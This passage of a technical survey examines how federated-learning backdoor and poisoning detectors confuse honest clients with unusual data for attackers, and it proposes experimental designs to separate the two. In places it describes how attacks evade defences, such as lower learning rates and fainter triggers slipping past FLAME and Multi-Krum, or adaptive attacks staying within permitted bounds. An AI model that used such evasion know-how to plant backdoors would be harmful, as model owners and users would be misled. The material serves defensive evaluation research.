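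The harm to an honest client also depends on how long an exclusion lasts. Some detectors drop one update and judge the client afresh in the next round. KeTS sets a client's trust score to zero if its update points more than 90° away from its previous one, and it selects clients with higher scores more often, so a score of zero probably ends the client's participation. If a detector bans clients permanently and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest client in each round, independently of other rounds, the client has a 63% chance of being banned within 100 rounds.

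*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists further harms, including damage to a client's reputation and lost payments where a system rewards participation. It suggests that developers ask whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. In the base-rate example, about ten honest clients are flagged for every malicious one, so excluding everyone flagged is worthwhile only if keeping one attacker does more than about ten times the harm of excluding one honest client. A hidden backdoor in a medical model could be that harmful, while a slight loss of accuracy in a keyboard might not be.

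### Robustness against fairness

Fair training gives more influence to clients for which the model performs poorly, while robust training gives less to clients that look unusual. These are often the same clients. Several methods try to satisfy both aims.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Basharat, Bian and colleagues, 2025) combines q-fair learning with a filter that removes a set number of the longest and shortest updates. Like H-nobs, this filter is likely to remove some of the high-loss clients that the training is meant to help. Removing the shortest updates could also exclude slow phones.

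FUSE uses the content of the updates instead. The server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and computes the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a weighted sum of these class updates with no negative weights, however unusual the client's mix of classes and however high its loss. FUSE first rejects updates whose weights add up to an implausibly large total, then those that fit such a sum worst.

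A client with only rare classes can pass this test, but the guarantee covers label skew alone, so an honest client whose camera changes every colour could fail it. An attacker can also pass by staying within the permitted sums. Such an attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% in training without an attack.

Bao and He found a limit that applies especially to rare classes. Their method needs the honest updates to reveal every class even after any f honest clients are removed, where f is the number of malicious clients. If each client has a single class, more than f honest clients must hold each class, because otherwise the attackers could outnumber the honest holders of a class and take their place. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, that allows at most three classes.

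*FedPCA* (2025) tries to distinguish clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels, since both have a high loss. It adds a dispersion score, which is high for common data and low for rare data. The method treats clients with high loss and low dispersion as having rare data, and those whose loss is unexpectedly high for their dispersion as mislabelled. Because it sorts clients into three groups, it could classify some as mislabelled even if every label were right. It also relies on measurements that clients send, which a malicious client could falsify.

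*FedTilt* (2025) has clients reduce the influence of outlying examples during local training. Other settings keep accuracy similar across clients and classes. It worked in a demonstration with two clients and artificial data, but a malicious client could ignore the procedure.

### Personalised models

Instead of avoiding wrong flags, a system can make them less costly with personalised models, which Ye and colleagues recommend as a protection against backdoors. Ditto, a method from 2021, produces such models by adding a penalty to local training. Client k chooses a personal model v that minimises

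Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − G‖²

Fₖ(v) is the error on the client's own data, G is the global model, and λ sets how strongly the personal model must resemble G.

Suppose the model has one parameter, an honest client's error is ½(v − 1)², and a detector has excluded this client, so the global model G has settled at 0. The client's best personal model is (1 + λG)/(1 + λ), where λ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled toward G. With λ = 0.25 the client gets 0.8, close to its own optimum of 1, and with λ = 4 it gets only 0.2. If an attack then moves G to −5, these values become −0.2 and −3.8. A small λ therefore reduces the harm to the client from both the wrongful exclusion and the poisoning.

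A small λ works well only for clients with enough data. A phone with ten photographs of a rare class depends on the global model, which performs poorly on that class if the detector has excluded the other phones that have examples of it. The exclusion therefore still harms the clients with the least data, including new ones that the detector has never flagged.

Bao and He also point out that Ditto still requires a robust global model. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their paper gives no worst-attack accuracy for Ditto on MNIST, EMNIST or AGNews, apparently because at least one attack made training collapse in every run.

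## Test designs that separate poisoning from heterogeneity

A run with no attackers measures how often a detector flags honest clients, but it cannot show whether the detector responds to poisoning. To test that, researchers have to vary the attack and the ordinary differences between clients separately, so that they can trace each change in the result to one or the other.

### Varying skew and attack separately

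The simplest such design has four runs: mild and strong skew, each with and without an attack, with everything else the same. Khan and colleagues did this for a trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in the attacked runs. The malicious clients used Stat-Opt, an untargeted attack that estimates the direction in which honest clients are moving each parameter and pushes the opposite way. The table gives the model's accuracy.

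| Split | Mild skew, no attack | Strong skew, no attack | Mild skew, attack | Strong skew, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet (α = 0.5, then 0.1) | 88% | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| FCJ (b = 0.1, then 0.9) | 89% | 84% | 84% | 75% |

Under the Dirichlet split, strong skew alone lowers accuracy by two points and the attack alone lowers it by eight. If these losses added up, the model trained with both would reach 78%. It reached 59%, so the combination accounts for 19 of the 29 points lost. Under FCJ, skew and the attack each lower accuracy by five points, which predicts 79%. The model reached 75%, so the combination accounts for only four of the 14 points lost. Multiplying the losses instead of adding them gives almost the same predictions, 78.2% and 79.3%.

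Leaving out any of the four runs can mislead. A researcher who tested only the strongly skewed Dirichlet clients would conclude that the attack lowers accuracy by 27 points, from 86% to 59%, although the drop is eight points when skew is mild.

The size of the combined effect depends on the split and the attack. The FCJ runs go from IID data to extreme skew, yet the combination lowers accuracy less than it does under the Dirichlet split. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of Dirichlet clients' honest updates. Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack that searches each round for the largest change the defence will let through, reduced accuracy at Dir(0.1) to 51%, compared with 59% under the weaker attack.

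The four runs do not show whether the trimmed mean protected the model less when clients were uneven or the attack does more damage to any model trained on uneven data. Running plain averaging under the same four conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

To test a detector, a researcher also has to record which clients it flags in each run. For the distance rule in the first worked example, the results are:

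| | No attacker | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| All honest clients ordinary | Flags an ordinary client | Flags the attacker |
| One honest client has the rare class | Flags the rare-class client | Flags the rare-class client |

In the top row, the detector flags the attacker when one joins, so it seems to work. In the bottom row, it flags the same client with or without an attacker. The false positive rate is 9% in both runs without an attacker, because the rule always drops one of the eleven clients. The difference between those runs is which client is flagged, an arbitrary one in the top row and the one with unusual data in the bottom row.

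### When several conditions change at once

Chen and colleagues' "ideal" and "practical" conditions differ in class mixes, device speeds and connections all at once. The team ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets of images, text and tables, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious and plain averaging on the server. They averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and recorded how much it varied, whereas many studies report the rate in the final round.

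In the ideal condition, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical one, the results depended on the attack and the dataset:

- On hospital discharge records, an attack that plants its backdoor on rare kinds of input stayed effective. Three other attacks did much worse, whatever the share of malicious clients.
- On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients worked well at one malicious share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Adding more attackers did not reliably make it stronger.
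- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still worked well.

Any of the three changes could have weakened the attacks. Uneven classes may have made the backdoors harder to learn, slow malicious clients may have trained too little, or the server may have lost some of their updates. FEMNIST is split by writer in both conditions, so a difference there cannot come from the split, but device speeds and connections still change together.

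Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to attackers being few and not joining every round. However, their configuration appears to use the same random selection and the same range of malicious shares in both conditions. If so, neither factor can explain the gap.

Khan and colleagues found that an attack did more damage when clients were heterogeneous, while Chen and colleagues found that attacks often did less damage. The results are compatible because the experiments differed. Khan and colleagues tested an untargeted attack against a defence, which heterogeneous clients can help an attacker evade. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors without a defence, and also slowed the clients down.

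Five runs would do much to separate the causes: one under the ideal condition, one for each of the three changes, and one with all three. If the three separate losses add up to the combined loss, the changes probably act independently. Otherwise, the researcher needs to run all eight combinations, or 16 runs if each combination also has a no-attack version.

### The same client, clean and poisoned

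In most tests, the malicious clients and the honest clients are different clients with different data. A matched pair removes this difference by producing two updates from one client:

1. Save the global model, the client's data and the order of its batches.
2. Train the client on its clean data and keep the update.
3. Poison part of the data and train again from the same global model, with the same learning rate and number of steps.
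4. Run the detector twice on the same round, once with each version, leaving the other clients' updates unchanged.

In the worked example, suppose the attacker would have sent (1.0, 0.0) if it were honest, so that poisoning shifts its update by (0.3, −0.4). If the rare-class client is in the round, the rule flags that client and not the attacker, whether or not the attacker's update is poisoned. If the rare-class client is poisoned instead, with the same shift, its update moves from (−0.2, 1.6) to (0.1, 1.2). This is still the furthest from the rest, so the rule flags both versions. In both cases, the flags depend on the clients' data, and poisoning does not change them.

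With many pairs, a researcher can count how often poisoning changes the decision. Suppose a detector judges 100 clients in both versions:

| | Flagged when poisoned | Not flagged when poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged when clean** | 25 | 5 |
| **Not flagged when clean** | 15 | 55 |

The true positive rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 30%. The detector flags 40 clients when they are poisoned, but it would have flagged 25 of them without poisoning. Poisoning caused the flag for only the other 15 clients, and it removed the flag from five others.

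Matching matters because attackers in published tests often differ from honest clients in ways unrelated to the attack. In Abacha and colleagues' tests, malicious clients made more passes over their data. Some simulations have an attacker participate in every round. Chen and colleagues point out that if a server selects 10% of clients at random each round, a given client has a 0.001% chance of joining five particular rounds in a row. A detector that uses clients' histories could identify such an attacker by how often it participates.

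The attackers' learning rate can also affect detection. In Li, Gu and colleagues' main tests, malicious clients trained at the same rate as honest ones. When the attackers halved their learning rate and used a fainter trigger, FLAME's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at Dir(0.9) fell from 99.0% to 30.5%, and Multi-Krum's fell from 93.5% to 5.5%. Both detectors may have been responding largely to the size of the model updates, but the comparison does not prove this because the trigger changed too.

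A less demanding version of the design follows one client before and after it turns malicious. Li, Gu and colleagues used it to test Coward, a detector that scores each client by how well its model has kept a pattern the server planted. Ten clients joined every round, and one behaved honestly for 20 rounds before it began to plant a backdoor. Its score then fell almost to zero, while the other nine clients' scores stayed high. Those nine act as a control, because a general change in the model would have lowered their scores too. The clients' data was only mildly uneven, at Dir(0.9), so the test does not show whether an honest client with very unusual data would also score low.

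### Sweeping the severity of skew

A sweep keeps the attack fixed and increases client heterogeneity in steps. Ye and colleagues used sweeps to find where detectors begin to fail, and Tusar and Sazid tested four levels of skew. Li, Gu and colleagues tested seven detectors at three levels on three datasets. Their results for DeepSight show why a sweep needs both error rates. Each cell gives the share of malicious clients caught, then the share of honest clients flagged.

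| Dataset | Dir(0.9) | Dir(0.6) | Dir(0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0% / 60.3% | 66.0% / 53.2% | 57.0% / 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.0% / 32.6% | 55.0% / 47.8% | 75.0% / 65.3% |

Client skew mostly changed how many clients DeepSight flagged. As skew increased, the share of malicious clients it flagged fell on CIFAR-10 and rose sharply on CIFAR-100, but the share of honest clients it flagged moved in the same direction. The gap between the two rates stayed between 12 and 14 points on CIFAR-10 and between 6 and 10 points on CIFAR-100, so at every level of skew DeepSight was only slightly better than chance at telling malicious clients from honest ones.

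Varying α usually changes client size as well as label skew, so a careful design varies label skew and quantity skew separately, with several runs at each level.

### Breaking results down by skew and speed

Ye et al. and Lyu et al. tested one kind of skew at a time, so they could tell, for example, that a detector failed under label skew but not under noise. This design requires a separate simulated population for each kind of skew.

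A researcher can also break down the results of a single test by type of honest client. Sun and colleagues grouped clients by loss, and Li, Gu and colleagues grouped them by the length of their updates. The five main studies of late clients did not report separate rates for fast and slow devices.

Breaking results down by one client trait can still mislead when traits are correlated. Suppose 80 honest clients are fast and 20 are slow, and 16 clients in each group hold a rare class. A detector that ignores speed but flags half of the rare-class clients and 5% of the others would flag about 41% of the slow clients and 14% of the fast ones, because 80% of the slow clients hold the rare class, compared with 20% of the fast ones.

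| | Rare class | Ordinary data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast clients | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3.2 of 64 (5%) | 11.2 of 80 (14%) |
| Slow clients | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0.2 of 4 (5%) | 8.2 of 20 (41%) |

In the last column, the detector flags slow phones about three times as often as fast ones, but the other columns show that speed makes no difference once the class mix is the same.

Small groups limit how finely researchers can break down the results. If the detector flags none of the four slow clients with ordinary data, the true flagging rate for such clients could still be about 50%, at the 95% confidence level. The test needs more clients of that kind. Running more rounds with the same four would not help much, because a detector tends to repeat its errors on the same client.

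### Planting a pattern and watching the response

Most detectors compare the updates that clients send. A server can also change the global model before sending it out, then check how each client's training affects that change.

In BackdoorIndicator (2024), the server trains the model to give arbitrary labels to images unrelated to the task. A client that plants a backdoor tends to preserve the labels that match its own target, while honest training tends to erase them. The server flags clients whose models still give one of these labels more than 95% of the time.

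Li, Gu and colleagues ran this check on models in which the server had planted nothing. Some honest clients' models still approached or passed the 95% threshold, because neural networks often label unfamiliar images with great confidence. The check could therefore flag a client that had no planted pattern to preserve. Any detector based on an intervention needs a placebo test like this one.

Coward reverses the logic, so that keeping the pattern counts as evidence of honesty:

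1. The server takes 1,000 unrelated images, such as handwritten characters when the task is CIFAR-10, and teaches the model a fixed label for each kind of character.
2. It adds a trigger of its own to a fifth of these images and teaches the model to label them all as class 8.
3. Clients train the model as usual and send it back.
4. The server shows each returned model the images with its trigger, and drops the client if the model labels fewer than 5% of them as class 8.

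The method relies on a finding by Li, Gu and colleagues that planting a second backdoor with a different target label makes the first fade much faster than ordinary training does. They suggest that a network treats all triggers as one region of unfamiliar inputs, so a new target label overwrites the old one.

The table compares Coward with BackdoorIndicator and Multi-Krum, giving malicious clients caught, then honest clients flagged.

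| Dataset and split | Multi-Krum | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dir(0.9) | 93.5% / 34.1% | 97.5% / 23.0% | 99.0% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Dir(0.3) | 57.5% / 38.1% | 93.0% / 31.0% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Dir(0.9) | 98.0% / 22.4% | 95.0% / 47.0% | 98.0% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Dir(0.3) | 2.0% / 33.1% | 76.0% / 43.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| EMNIST, Dir(0.9) | 100.0% / 22.2% | 99.0% / 57.8% | 98.0% / 1.6% |
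| EMNIST, Dir(0.3) | 9.0% / 32.3% | 96.0% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

Coward caught nearly every attacker at both levels of skew, so its signal responds to poisoning. Heterogeneity also affects it, since the share of honest clients flagged rose two- to fivefold as the data became more uneven. Li, Gu and colleagues explain that honest clients with very skewed data may also forget the pattern. For instance, a client with only cat pictures may teach its model to label everything "cat", including images with the server's trigger.

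The false positive rate also depended on the label chosen for the planted pattern. When Li, Gu and colleagues tried classes 1 to 9 on CIFAR-10 at Dir(0.9), the rate ranged from 4.0% to 17.8%, averaging 9.1%. Class 8, which the main tests used, had the lowest rate, but a real server could not know that. None of the nine tests used class 0, the attacker's target. According to the paper, two backdoors with the same target reinforce each other, so choosing the attacker's target would probably hide the attacker.

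Device speed could confound this method in a different way. A slow client that takes few training steps has less time to overwrite the pattern. Slow honest clients would therefore usually pass, but slow malicious ones might too. Li, Gu and colleagues did not vary device speed.

### Calibrating the threshold on reference scores

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold from reference cases without knowing the detector's error rates. The server needs scores from n clients it knows to be honest, and it chooses δ, the false positive rate it will accept. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 reference scores and δ = 5%, it is the 95th smallest.

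A new honest client's score then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. The guarantee requires the new score to be exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

Client heterogeneity can break this condition. Suppose the reference clients' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold for δ = 5% is about 1.64 above the average. If real honest clients' scores have the same average but a standard deviation of 2, because their data varies more, about 21% of those clients will exceed the threshold. The reference scores have to vary as much as real clients' scores, which is hard for a server to check when it cannot see the clients' data.

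Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, use synthetic images to avoid relying on client data. The server generates pictures of each class with an image generator and runs every client's model on them. For each picture it computes the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure. A client's score is its average entropy over the synthetic pictures. Alharbi and colleagues expect poisoned models to have unusual scores, because learning a backdoor and the real task together makes a model less certain.

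However, the server sets the threshold from the clients' own scores in each round, not from the synthetic data. It keeps clients whose scores fall between the δ/2 and 1 − δ/2 quantiles and flags the rest. With the chosen δ of 0.6, it keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so it would flag about 60% of clients even if none were malicious. The guarantee is therefore weak, because it allows a false positive rate of up to 60%.

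The reported error rates do not fit this rule. With 40% of clients malicious, Alharbi and colleagues report catching every malicious client and flagging 17% of honest ones at Dir(0.9) and 20% at Dir(0.5). But a rule that flags 60% of all clients must flag at least a third of the honest ones, even if it catches every attacker. With δ = 0.25, the rule flags only 25% of all clients, but catching the reported 75% of attackers would require flagging at least 30%.

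The rule would also have difficulty catching every attacker if poisoning always raises entropy, as Alharbi and colleagues argue it does for backdoors. Suppose 12 of 30 clients are malicious and have the 12 highest scores. The rule drops the nine clients with the highest scores, all malicious, and the nine with the lowest, all honest. It keeps the 12 in the middle, three of which are malicious. The true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 50%.

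Honest clients may not be exchangeable with one another either. An honest client whose data has a single class may produce a confident model in every round, and the rule could flag it each time while the average false positive rate stayed within the guarantee. A flagged client also does not receive the next global model and keeps training its old one, so its model probably becomes more unusual and more likely to be flagged again. Alharbi and colleagues instead propose sending flagged clients the global model with a little noise added.

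It is also unclear how well entropy on the synthetic images reflects a model's behaviour on real data. The images are deliberately stylised, with exaggerated brushstrokes, and Alharbi and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage that they don't resemble the real ones. In their tests, scoring with real CIFAR-10 images led to slightly higher accuracy.

A closer use of conformal prediction would need reference clients. The server could train simulated honest clients on public or synthetic data, with realistic mixes of classes, sizes and devices, and set the threshold from their scores. The operator could then check the threshold on a few real devices known to be honest, such as its own test phones.

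### Learning a profile of honest clients

A server can also take its reference from the clients themselves, during a period when it trusts them. In *GShield*, training begins with 5, 10 or 15 "safe" rounds in which the server assumes there are no attackers. It measures the similarity between clients' gradients for the network's last layer, splits the clients into two clusters, and treats the larger, denser one as honest. The average μ and standard deviation σ of that cluster's similarity scores become the profile. In later rounds, the server keeps client i only if

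|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and z is a fixed limit.

The tests used 50 clients, half of which joined each round, with data split by Dir(0.5). Malicious clients relabelled every example of one class as another. The table shows the share of that class that the final model still classified correctly, with 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds.

| Dataset | GShield | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME |
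|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 76.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Network intrusions | 83.7% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

GShield protected the targeted class best on all four datasets. But the malicious clients joined only after the safe rounds, so the method's main assumption held in these tests. With 15 safe rounds instead of five, the targeted-class figure rose to 91.2% on network intrusions but fell to 62.3% on darknet traffic and 88.4% on EMNIST.

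The profile may also exclude the honest clients that most need protection, because it covers only the larger cluster. Suppose that 80 honest clients have similarity scores around 0.80 and 20 with rare data have scores around 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If the server builds its profile from the 80, a typical rare-data client lies eight standard deviations from the average, and any sensible limit excludes it. If the profile covered all 100 clients, the average would be 0.72 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the rare-data client would lie 1.9 standard deviations away and pass a limit of 2. However, a malicious client with a score of 0.50 would also pass, although it would lie six standard deviations from the average of the narrower profile.

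A profile built from the first five rounds could be too narrow for the fiftieth. Early in training, the model has learned little, and honest clients may largely agree on how to improve it. Their updates may diverge later, once the model has learned the common patterns and only the differences between clients remain. In cross-device training, most clients in later rounds would also be new to the server, so the profile would be based on different clients.

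*GShield*'s tests varied the malicious share from 5% to 25% but kept the skew at Dir(0.5), so they do not show how well the profile works as honest clients' data become more uneven. They also measured the model's performance but not how many honest clients the server excluded. The stated aim is to remove both malicious and "low-quality" updates, so a test of that aim would count excluding an honest client with poor data as a success.

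### Comparing the designs

In any of these designs, testing against a fixed attack overstates a detector's performance, because a real attacker can adapt to the detector's rule, as Khan and colleagues did against FLDetector. The table shows which explanations for a detector's results each design can rule out.

| Design | Can rule out | Cannot rule out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | That poisoning caused the flags | That the detector misses attackers | Dao and colleagues |
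| Skew and attack varied separately | That skew alone, or the attack alone, caused the whole loss | That another kind of skew would give a different result | Khan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| Data, devices and connections changed together | That results from ideal conditions always carry over | That any one of the three caused the change | Chen and colleagues |
| Matched pairs | That the client's data or device caused the flag | That the detector fails on clients outside the test | Li, Gu and colleagues, before and after one client's attack |
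| Sweep of skew severity | That a result holds only at one level of skew | That client size, which often changes with α, caused the failure | Ye and colleagues, Li, Gu and colleagues |
| Results by skew type and device speed | That a good average hides a group with many false flags | That a trait nobody recorded caused the flags | Ye and colleagues (skew type), Sun and colleagues (loss) |
| Server intervention with a placebo run | That flags appear without the intervention | That honest clients with skewed data respond as attackers do | Li, Gu and colleagues |
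| Threshold from reference scores | That the researcher tuned the threshold to the attack | That real honest clients vary more than the reference ones | Alharbi and colleagues, in part |
| Profile of early honest behaviour | That the method needs outside data | That attackers were present early, or that honest clients changed later | *GShield* |
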